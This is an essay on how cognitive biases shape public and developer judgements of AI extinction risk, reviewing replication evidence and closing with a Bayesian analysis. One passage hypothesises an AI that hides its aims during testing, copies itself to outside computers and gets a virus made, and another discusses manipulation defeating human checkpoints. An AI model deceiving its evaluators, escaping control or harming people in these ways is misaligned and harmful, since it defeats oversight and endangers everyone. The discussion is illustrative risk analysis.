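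The disagreement with Parfit is about whether to count the people who would live in the future if humanity survived. Philosophers are divided on this, and the public seems to be too. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was near the middle of the scale. Someone who thinks the world doesn't get better in this case could consistently find extinction terrible without finding it uniquely bad.

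The effect of the reminder suggests that many people had not thought about the future before answering. But the reminder was that humanity could have a long future if some people survived, and some participants may have taken this as a hint about the right answer. The last version is even harder to apply to real life because its imagined future had no war, crime or sadness, while people in the separate survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

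Schubert and colleagues put the original question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, recruiting them partly through an effective altruism newsletter. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This view may have led them to the cause, or they may have learned it from other supporters. In a blog post about the research, Schubert (2019) concluded that most people's views on extinction may be unstable, partly because they have rarely thought about it.

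### From badness to priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies in the United States and China. When they asked Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". But when another group of Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This also suggests that people judge a problem differently when they can compare it with others.

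In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. Half answered straight away, and their median answer was 20%. The other half first considered a threat to a city of one million people, which was meant to make the scale of extinction clearer, and their median answer was 9.5%.

An answer of 9.5% is still remarkably high. Suppose someone would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain. If every life counts equally, a threat to eight billion people would deserve the same priority at a probability of 1 in 8,000, and 9.5% is about 760 times higher. If people weigh a threat by multiplying its probability by *N*^*b*, their answer implies that *b* is at most 0.26, close to the figure from the water study. The calculation is rough, since people asked for a percentage between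 0 and 100 are unlikely to write 0.0125%, and they may not have been weighing deaths at all. But the answer is probably the most direct evidence that scope insensitivity extends to human extinction.

But lowering the threshold did not change people's priorities. Participants also chose between spending on extinction risks and on five current problems, using a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.54 for those who had not considered the city and 0.64 for those who had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

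In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most participants learned the method, but their priorities and thresholds were about the same as those of people without the training. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

People's priorities may be hard to change. Most participants thought that society could reduce the risk of extinction, but some may have doubted that more money would achieve much. Others may have put helping people who are suffering now ahead of protecting future generations. People could hold either view without being insensitive to numbers, and Coleman and colleagues did not test these explanations in detail.

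Scope insensitivity affects how bad an outcome seems, not how likely it seems. It may therefore help explain why someone who believes AI catastrophe is a danger gives it low priority, but it can't explain why others don't believe it is one.

It also doesn't fully explain low priority, because extinction would kill the person judging it along with everyone she loves. The shoppers in Atlanta were paying to protect distant birds, but someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction in her lifetime sees the same chance that it will kill her and her family. Even if her *b* were zero, so that eight billion deaths felt no worse to her than the deaths in her own household, she would still have a strong reason to want the risk reduced.

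## Optimism bias and the avoidance of unpleasant prospects

Fear of their own death gives people a reason to want extinction prevented, but it won't motivate those who expect to survive. Psychologists have reported for decades that people expect misfortune to strike others rather than themselves, and Kahneman called optimism "the most significant of the cognitive biases".

Optimism bias means expecting better outcomes than the evidence warrants, and writers use the name for three claims. The first, comparative optimism, is that people rate their own risk as lower than the average person's. The second is that people underestimate their risk outright, much as students underestimate how long a thesis will take and finish weeks later than they predicted. The third is that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. A person can show one of these tendencies without the others.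 A smoker who puts his own risk of lung cancer at 30% and the average smoker's at 40% is comparatively optimistic, but if the true figure is 15% for both, he is too pessimistic about himself.

### Safer than average

The psychologist Neil Weinstein made comparative optimism famous in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones.

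Later researchers mostly asked people to rate their own chance of experiencing an event on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Some people are safer than average, but others must then be less safe, so unbiased answers should average zero. For bad events, the average is usually negative.

In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn found a flaw in this reasoning. Suppose that 10% of people will get a disease and that everyone knows their own fate. Those who will get it answer +3. The other 90% have no chance of getting it, which is a little below the average risk of 10%, so they answer −1. The average is

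0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.6

This looks like optimism, although nobody has made a mistake. The unlucky 10% would have to answer +9 to balance the others, but the scale stops at +3.

If a fraction *f* of people will suffer the event, the same reasoning gives an average of 4*f* − 1, so rarer events produce more apparent optimism. For lung cancer, which affects about 6% of people in Britain, the average would be −0.76. Researchers have mostly asked about rare misfortunes like this. A wider scale should reduce the problem, and one study found less comparative optimism on a scale from −100 to +100 than on one from −4 to +4.

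Even a perfect scale would not remove the problem, because small samples often miss the few people who will be affected. A random group of ten people has a 54% chance of including nobody who will get a disease that affects 6% of the population.

People don't know whether they will get a disease, but they know some of their risk factors, such as whether they smoke or have a family history of it. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, everyone thinks it affects 10%, and everyone takes a test. The test is positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. People who correctly combine their result with their belief about the average will estimate their own risk at about 31% after a positive test and 3% after a negative one. Only about 21% of people test positive, so the average estimate is about 8.5%. People look optimistic because this is lower than the 10% they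 give the average person, but it is more than eight times the true average risk.

Rare good events can separate real optimism from this arithmetic. Optimists should think they are more likely than average to live past 90. But most people won't live that long, so if the arithmetic explains the results, the average answer should be negative. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) asked about both common and rare good events. According to a *Correction* (2017) that reprints their results, the average answer was +1.28 for owning a home, which participants thought 72% of people would do, and −0.45 for living past 90, which they thought 23% would do. Harris and colleagues found no optimism across five studies that controlled for the statistical problems. In two of them, people gave severe outcomes higher probabilities than neutral ones.

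Replication can't settle this dispute, because repeating a study also repeats any flaw in its method. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* lists a 2020 replication of another Weinstein study as successful, with a weaker effect (*d* = −0.40) than in the original. Harris and Hahn never denied that the pattern recurs, only that it shows optimism.

Research on driving avoids the problem of the lopsided scale. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, a close replication with 1,203 participants, most people rated themselves well above the median for safety and skill, although no more than half of any group can be above its median. But drivers may define good driving differently, each judging by what they do well. Confidence in a skill also may not extend to dangers the skill can't prevent.

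The claim that people underestimate risks outright has even less support for rare misfortunes. People tend to overestimate small percentages, as in the letter experiments, and Harris and colleagues cite several studies in which people overestimated the likelihood of bad events relative to neutral ones.

### Good news and bad news

In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan reported that people learn more from good news than from bad. In the standard version of their task, participants estimate their chances of experiencing 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or serious illness. After each estimate they see how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimate their own chances again. A statistic of 30% is good news for someone who guessed 40% and bad news for someone who guessed 20%. Participants moved their estimates further towards the statistic when the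 news was good.

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that unbiased people could produce the same result. Imagine a woman who puts her own risk of robbery at 10% because she lives in a quiet street, and the average person's at 40%. She then learns that the average is 30%. To work out what she should now believe, convert each probability to odds by dividing it by the probability that the event doesn't happen. If she still thinks that she is safer than average to the same degree, then

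*new odds* = *odds of the statistic* × (*odds of her own first estimate* ÷ *odds of her guess for the average person*)

This gives odds of 0.43 × (0.11 ÷ 0.67), or about 0.07, which is a probability of 6.7%. She should lower her estimate, because the world is safer than she thought. But an experimenter who compares only her 10% with the 30% will class this as bad news and conclude that she refused to learn from it.

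Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that two earlier studies had asked for both estimates and sorted the news correctly. The asymmetry remained, because few answers had been in the wrong category. They also compared 32 people's answers with the formula and found that the answers departed from it more after bad news than after good. In *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, another group made the same comparison with 27 people. The participants revised more after good news (*d* = 0.48), whereas the formula predicted more revision after bad.

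Shah and colleagues had also tested pleasant events and found the reverse pattern, with people learning more from bad news. Garrett and Sharot blamed the choice of events. Some, such as receiving a present, were almost certain to happen, so people had little room to raise their estimates. Most of the others were rare, which can make even random answers look biased. When Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who answered at random about mostly rare events, these participants seemed optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. They then tested real people on everyday events whose frequencies centred on 50%, and found that these people learned more from good news than from bad about both pleasant and unpleasant events.

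The simulation is a strong answer to the experiments on pleasant events, but it also partly supports the critics. It shows that the task can produce an optimism bias from random numbers unless researchers choose the events carefully or correct for the imbalance.

Later research tested events that people care little about, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. If people revise their estimates unequally even for these events, a wish for good outcomes can't be the reason. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported such unequal revision in three preregistered studies with 300 people in all, though the results varied between samples and methods of analysis.

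In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) pointed out that Burton and colleagues had run a fourth experiment, with 200 people, but left it out of their combined figures. With it included, only one of four supplementary analyses showed a clear asymmetry, though the other three came close to the usual threshold for significance. Garrett and Sharot's own non-preregistered study of 100 people found no asymmetry in its main tests. They also tried three other methods from the dispute. Two showed that people revised more when an event was more likely than expected, and the third showed the opposite.

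FORRT's *Optimism where there is none* records this as a failed replication. But Garrett and Sharot deliberately changed the answer scale and the mix of events, so they did not test whether repeating Burton and colleagues' design would give the same result. Their scattered results also support the complaint that the findings depend too much on the method of analysis.

People probably revise beliefs about their own lives somewhat more in response to good news than to bad, since this asymmetry has appeared with balanced events and in comparisons with the formula. Those comparisons used only about 30 people each, though, and the asymmetry may not be stable. Researchers in France compared 65 people tested during the COVID-19 pandemic with 58 tested before or after it. The pandemic group showed almost no asymmetry, mainly because they responded less to good news. The bias may therefore be weakest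 when a danger is hard to ignore.

### A fate that everyone shares

Comparative optimism is the belief that one's own risk is lower than other people's. It has no basis in the case of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because everyone faces the same risk. Some people might imagine themselves among the few survivors of a slightly smaller catastrophe, but that is different from believing that the catastrophe won't happen.

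The asymmetry in learning could still matter, because a person can respond unequally to good and bad news about a shared danger. The evidence is mixed for a danger like extinction, which threatens both the person and the population. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014), Garrett and Sharot found that people's existing beliefs could explain the asymmetry for risks to the population, but not for risks to themselves.

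Climate change is a closer parallel, since it is a shared danger whose worst effects lie in the future. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 47% of 604 participants gave more weight to good news about the climate, 33% gave more weight to bad news, and the rest treated them equally. The average difference in weight was small (*d* = 0.16). People who favoured good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, but this bias explained less than 1% of the variation in behaviour between people.

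Responding more strongly to good news than to bad can have little effect on a person's final opinion. Suppose a reader sees, in turn, warnings that put the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and reassurances that put it at 2%. If she always moves halfway towards the latest figure, her estimate eventually moves between 8% and 14%, an average of 11%. If she moves halfway after a reassurance but only two fifths of the way after a warning, it moves between about 7% and 12%, an average of just under 10%. Her bias lowers her estimate slightly but doesn't lead her to dismiss the danger.

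People also tend to be gloomier about society than about themselves. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022), in *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, surveyed 1,145 Americans in the last week of March 2020, as states were ordering people to stay at home. About 36% thought they were less likely to catch COVID-19 than others of their age and sex, 19% thought they were more likely, and 45% thought they were equally likely. Yet 90% thought the virus posed a high danger to the human population. The two questions are not fully comparable, since one asked about infection and the other about danger, and Harris and Hahn's objection applies to the comparison with other people. Still, few respondents who felt personally safe seem to have concluded that there was little to worry about.

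People's optimism about their own risk from COVID-19 also had limits. *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kuper-Smith, Doppelhofer and colleagues, 2021) followed people in Britain, the United States and Germany in spring 2020. Participants thought they were less likely than others to catch the virus or pass it on, but not less likely to have severe symptoms.

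Views about AI and work may follow a similar pattern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites a poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In a separate survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32% expected AI to mean fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. These answers don't contradict each other, because people can be concerned about an outcome without expecting it, and AI could put many people out of work while most keep their jobs.

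Extinction would kill everyone. If the public sees it as a problem for society, people's usual pessimism about society should raise their estimates of how likely it is. Untrained participants in Coleman and colleagues' experiment gave extinction a median probability of 12%, which is too high to suggest that they were denying the risk.

People might be pessimistic about humanity's future and optimistic about their own without noticing that the two views conflict. Someone could give humanity a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years and put her own chance of dying in that time, from any cause, at 5%. Those answers are inconsistent, because her own chance of dying must be at least as high as the chance that everyone dies. A survey could detect this mistake by asking the same people for both figures, even if no one knows the true risk of extinction.

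### Reminders of death

Another explanation for public indifference is that people can't bear to think about dying. In a paper on how to win public support for regulating AI, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a warning of extinction reminds people of their own death, which sets off psychological defences that lead them to minimise or reject the warning. They suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". They also blame people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth and to lose interest in anything remote from personal experience.

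Researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what moves people. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last.

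This is useful evidence for choosing slogans, but weak evidence about fear of death. The method only ranks messages, so even the lowest-ranked message can persuade people. Messages about jobs may have ranked highest because jobs are familiar, not because people were defending themselves against thoughts of dying.

Some of the paper's other evidence counts against the idea that reminders of death make people turn away. Participants in focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and internet searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply when such cases were in the news, so people were seeking out stories about death. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and attribute its success to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. That supports their point about personal experience,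 but if reminders of death made people turn away, memories of bombed cities should have made the film harder to watch.

The idea of a defence comes from terror management theory, according to which people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their culture's values. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral topic, such as watching television. All of them then read essays that praise or criticise their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly. Hundreds of studies reported effects of this kind, and a 2010 meta-analysis put the average *d* at 0.82. But small studies should sometimes produce negative effects by chance, and almost none of the published effects were negative, so many failures probably went unpublished.

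Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated one of the founding experiments in 21 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's *d*, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Some of the laboratories had advice from the original researchers, but this did not produce the effect. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, reanalysed the data many times, varying which participants and laboratories they included, and most of the analyses favoured no effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two further experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that also failed to find the effect.

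The theory still has defenders, and even one of its longstanding critics says that his own laboratory has reproduced the effect more than a dozen times. One part of the theory has replicated better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found in 22 laboratories, with 3,447 participants, that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. The effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. This timing fits poorly with the idea of avoidance, because people who pushed such thoughts away at once should have had fewer of them at first.

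Patients may well avoid a painful conversation about cancer, but the theory's best-known experiments measured patriotism, not whether people turned away from a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying the theory to AI. A direct test would give people two equally detailed warnings about AI, one ending in human extinction and the other in a permanent but survivable loss of control, and record which one they stopped reading.

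### The people who build the systems

A bias among AI developers could matter more than one among the public, because developers help decide whether a system is safe enough to release. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch drafted a list of biases that might mislead developers, choosing ones he thought had replicated well. He was concerned with systems that people could not stop after release. He argued that without an established science for recognising such a system beforehand, developers would have to rely on intuition.

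One bias on Critch's list is the illusion of control, in which people expect a higher chance of personal success than the facts warrant. The psychologist Ellen Langer named it in 1975. In her best-known experiment, office workers who had picked their own lottery ticket asked for over four times as much money to sell it as those who had been given one. Critch cites a later meta-analysis of 53 experiments. Unlike lottery players, who have no influence over the draw, engineers have some control over the systems they build, so it is harder to show that they overestimate it.

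Critch also thought developers might grow fond of a system through daily exposure, or keep working on a dangerous design because they had already invested so much in it. He expected optimism bias to make them think their own systems were safer than other people's.

Comparative optimism applies to AI companies because they share the consequences of a catastrophe but not the responsibility for causing it. The head of an AI company can sincerely warn that AI might kill everyone and still believe that the danger comes mainly from competitors. The leaders of several large AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, so they acknowledged the general danger, but signing it did not show how dangerous they thought their own systems were.

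Harris and Hahn's objection applies here too. If one of ten companies is much more dangerous than the rest, the other nine are safer than average and would be right to say so. A survey in which nearly every company called itself safer than average would therefore be weak evidence of optimism bias.

Critch offered no measurements of developers, and no published experiment seems to have tested his list on them. The indirect evidence is thin. In the COVID-19 survey, Globig and colleagues found that people with a stronger sense of control over their lives tended to see less risk from the virus, both to themselves and to the public. Both links only just reached the usual threshold for significance, and a sense of control over one's life differs from confidence in software. Optimism among developers could also have causes other than bias. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are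 less likely to take a job building it, and those who do take one have careers and money at stake.

Safety tests could show whether developers are too optimistic about their own models, because models fail them often enough to provide a base rate. Before each test, engineers could write down the chance that their own model will fail, and engineers at other companies could do the same without knowing whose model it is. If the builders' forecasts were consistently too low and the outsiders' were not, that would be evidence of this bias. The evidence would concern ordinary failures, but those are the ones developers learn from before they face a system they might not be able to stop.

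## Biases that exaggerate danger, and what an appeal to bias can prove

Optimism makes people underestimate danger, but psychologists have also described reactions that make people overestimate it. AI catastrophe has several of the features that provoke these reactions. Anyone who attributes public calm about AI to bias will therefore face opponents who explain alarm about it the same way.

### Dread

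In the late 1970s, Slovic, Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people how risky they found 30 activities and technologies, such as nuclear power, motor vehicles and swimming, and how new, controllable or deadly each one seemed. Slovic summarized this research in *Science* in 1987. The ratings fell along two main dimensions, how dreaded a hazard is and how unknown it is. Dreaded hazards seem uncontrollable, unfair and able to kill many people at once, while unknown hazards are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was. Experts' ratings depend more on estimates of deaths, as Truong, Puranam and Koçak note in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI.

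Two lay groups, students and members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic group), ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet both lay groups thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried about a disastrous year. That worry may be sensible, so a high rating for perceived risk doesn't prove that someone has overestimated a probability.

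Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the study with online participants in 2016 and found broadly the same two dimensions. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had objected that this research relied on group averages, which hide differences between people. He found that the dimensions explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk in individual answers.

Dread can also lead people into greater danger. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people drove instead of flying. But Spaniards did not switch to cars after the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

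An AI catastrophe would score high on both dimensions. People may therefore call it a grave risk while thinking it quite unlikely, and researchers can't separate the two judgements if their survey asks only how risky AI is.

### Small probabilities

In the experiments comparing description with experience, people who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight. Kahneman and Tversky had already included this tendency in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. In one of their problems, 83% of participants preferred to lose 5 Israeli pounds for certain rather than face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss is the same. In another, 72% preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to winning 5 for certain.

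In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced 94% of the results, though the effects were often weaker.

In a 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman replaced each probability *p* with a decision weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* ÷ (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*)

If *γ* is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, they estimated *γ* at 0.69, which gives the weights in the table.

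| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

Someone who reads that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone might, on this account, act as if the chance were 4%. But the estimate of *γ* came from 25 graduate students choosing between sums of money, so the figures are only a rough guide to anything else. The weights also describe choices rather than beliefs, so a person can accept the 1% figure and still give it too much influence. Kahneman and Tversky added that people sometimes ignore very small probabilities, and the formula doesn't predict when they will.

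### Probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is, which he called probability neglect. His main evidence was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance of the outcome rose from 1% to 99%, the median offer rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

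Peter McGraw and two colleagues offered another explanation in 2010. People can easily multiply $20 by a probability but have no obvious way to multiply a shock by one, so they may pay less attention to the odds of anything that lacks a price, whether or not it frightens them. Pachur and colleagues found a similar pattern when people chose between drugs with unpleasant side effects. Their study supports the basic finding but did not directly repeat the shock experiment.

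Probability neglect can lead people to underestimate danger as well as exaggerate it. The students offered a lot to avoid a 1% chance of a shock but surprisingly little to avoid a nearly certain one. Similarly, someone who reacts the same way to a 0.01% chance of AI catastrophe as to a 10% chance could be overreacting to the first and underreacting to the second.

Some critics think the argument for prioritising AI catastrophe itself neglects probability. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares it to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the loss from being wrong is infinite. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other problem. This is a good objection to using infinities. It doesn't apply to someone who puts the risk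 at 5% and counts only the eight billion people now alive, which gives an expected 400 million deaths. Richards and colleagues would reject the 5%, but that is a disagreement about how likely extinction is, not evidence that anyone ignored its probability.

### Alarm that feeds on itself

Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *availability cascade* in 1999. In such a cascade, a few people voice a fear, reports of it make the danger easier to bring to mind, and more people then voice it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein's examples included the alarm in the late 1970s over chemical waste buried at Love Canal, in New York State. They picked their cases because they thought the alarm had been excessive, so the cases don't show how often public alarm is mistaken.

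The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had created cascades in the laboratory two years earlier. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, and the other with two dark and one light. Participants took turns to draw a ball in private from one of the urns, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. Suppose the first two people guess the mostly light urn and the third draws a dark ball. She should still agree with them, because their two light draws outweigh her dark one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the announcements stop adding information. The chance that the first two draws both mislead is ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 in 9.

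Cascades often formed, and some were wrong. But when Georg Weizsäcker combined the data from 13 such experiments in 2010, he found that people relied too much on their own draws and followed others less often than they should have. The experiments also leave out publicity and the fear of disapproval, so they test only part of Kuran and Sunstein's account.

A cascade can spread calm as easily as alarm. If the first few experts a journalist calls dismiss AI catastrophe, others who disagree may keep quiet, and their silence will look like agreement.

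### Linda the bank teller

A story can also seem too likely because it is detailed. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims,

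*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ *P*(*A*)

Ranking the combination higher is called the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

Critics replied that the participants might not have understood the words as the researchers intended. "Bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone in either group. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig also argued that the effect would disappear if researchers asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. He and Kahneman tested this in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but their three experiments gave mixed results.

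Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the 2001 design with 1,032 people. Each participant saw only one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" (*d* = 0.49). A third wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", was meant to rule out the misreading and averaged 19.6.

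The same participants read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. On average, they thought that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, so the averages showed no conjunction fallacy. This is possibly because the extra detail fitted him less well. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists.

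The Linda effect is therefore real and of medium size, but adding a fitting detail doesn't always produce it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the conjunction fallacy had survived every test designed to disprove it, which now seems too strong. In the original study, 89% of people who saw both statements contradicted themselves. The replication can't show how many would do so, because none of its participants saw both.

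### Detailed dooms and detailed reassurances

The fallacy also affects forecasts. In a study that Yudkowsky cites, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave significantly higher estimates, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

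A story about AI can work in the same way. Suppose that a company builds a system that can do its own research, the system hides its aims during testing, it copies itself to outside computers, it persuades a laboratory to make a virus, and the virus kills nearly everyone. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, and the first also has a 70% chance, the whole story has a probability of

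0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Each step is more likely than not, and each makes the next easier to believe, so a reader could easily estimate a probability well above 17%. For some of these steps, even 70% is a high estimate.

However, showing that this story is improbable doesn't show that AI catastrophe is improbable, because a catastrophe could happen in other ways. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. For example, if seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A writer who wants to persuade will usually tell one vivid story, although a dull list of possible routes might make a better case.

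Reassurances can be too detailed as well. Someone might say that AI is safe because developers will test every system, the tests will reveal any dangerous aims, companies will withhold systems that fail, and their competitors will do the same. If all four claims have to be true, and each has a 90% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the reassurance has about a 66% chance of holding. The other 34% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the probability of catastrophe, since people might still be lucky or find another defence.

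Some lists of safeguards don't have this weakness. Richards and colleagues argue that a hostile system would have to get past several "checkpoints" where people could intervene. For instance, it would need humans until mining, power generation, chip-making and transport were all automatic. If any one checkpoint would be enough to stop the system, each extra one makes people safer. If four independent checkpoints each fail 30% of the time, all four will fail about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

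The weak point is the word "independent". Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system is so good at manipulating people that it can get past every checkpoint. The chance of total failure is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107

or about 13 times as high as before. Richards and colleagues do consider manipulation. They reply that the best defence is to work on present-day scams and misinformation, much as companies train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That would help against weaker systems, but it is not much of an answer for the superintelligent system that they have assumed for the sake of argument.

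### Each side diagnoses the other

Truong and colleagues used three language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In a 2026 revision of the study, they sorted the arguments about extinction by whether the speaker was pessimistic or optimistic. Six pessimists said that complacency or denial was delaying work on safety. They argued that people feel safe because nothing terrible has happened yet, and that researchers avoid or suppress unsettling conclusions.

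The optimists had their own explanations for the pessimists' fear. Two blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers and the habit of treating machines as people. One attributed the fear to status anxiety among prominent men used to being the cleverest person in the room, and another compared the belief in doom to a new religion. Critics also accuse pessimists of what Stefan Schubert has called sleepwalk bias, the assumption that people will do little to avert a disaster they can see coming.

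These accusations make up only about ten of the 216 arguments in the study's list. Most of the others are about AI itself, and the disagreements generally start there too. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that designers can control how AI behaves, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligent system is impossible. In the first version of Truong and colleagues' study, 37% of disagreements about extinction began with a claim about causes, 27% with a forecast and about 1% with a moral judgement.

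Podcast guests are not typical of either side, and language models did most of the sorting. The study also covers the reasons people give in public, which may not be the reasons that convinced them. Even a correct diagnosis of LeCun's or Yampolskiy's psychology would not settle whether designers can control a superintelligent system.

### What calm and alarm are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what an accusation of bias can achieve. Suppose that someone starts with a 10% probability that the danger from AI is real, and then notices that most people are calm. How far this should reassure her depends on how likely people would be to stay calm in each case:

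*P*(real given calm) = *P*(calm given real) × 0.1 ÷ [*P*(calm given real) × 0.1 + *P*(calm given unreal) × 0.9]

If the danger is unreal, people would stay calm with a probability of 0.95. If it is real and they are good judges of risk, they would stay calm with a probability of only 0.2. Her estimate should then fall to

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855) ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. But if bias would keep people calm with a probability of 0.8 even when the danger is real, their calm tells her much less.

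| Chance that people stay calm if the danger is real | Her estimate after seeing that they are calm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.6% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

In the last row, people are equally likely to be calm whether or not the danger is real, so their calm isn't evidence either way and her estimate returns to 10%. Their calm could raise it above 10% only if people were more likely to stay calm when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bias can therefore weaken calm as evidence of safety, but the bias itself isn't evidence of danger.

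Reading about these biases only takes away a reason not to worry, but the order in which people learn things can hide this. If she first trusts the public and drops to 2%, then reads about the biases and goes back up to 9%, she will feel as though psychology has given her a reason to worry. Any case for going above 10% has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about how AI systems behave.

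The same holds for alarm. With the original figures, people become alarmed with a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't, so general alarm should raise her estimate from 10% to 64%. If dread and publicity would alarm them with a probability of 0.6 even when the danger isn't real, her estimate should rise only to about 13%. An optimist who shows that the public is prone to panic has shown that its alarm is weak evidence of danger, but not that AI is safe.

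The 0.8 and the 0.6 do not come from any experiment. The replications show that some biases are real and others doubtful, but they do not show how a whole society would react to this particular danger. The numbers also represent public opinion as a single piece of evidence. Someone who has examined the arguments herself has less reason to rely on how calm or alarmed other people are.

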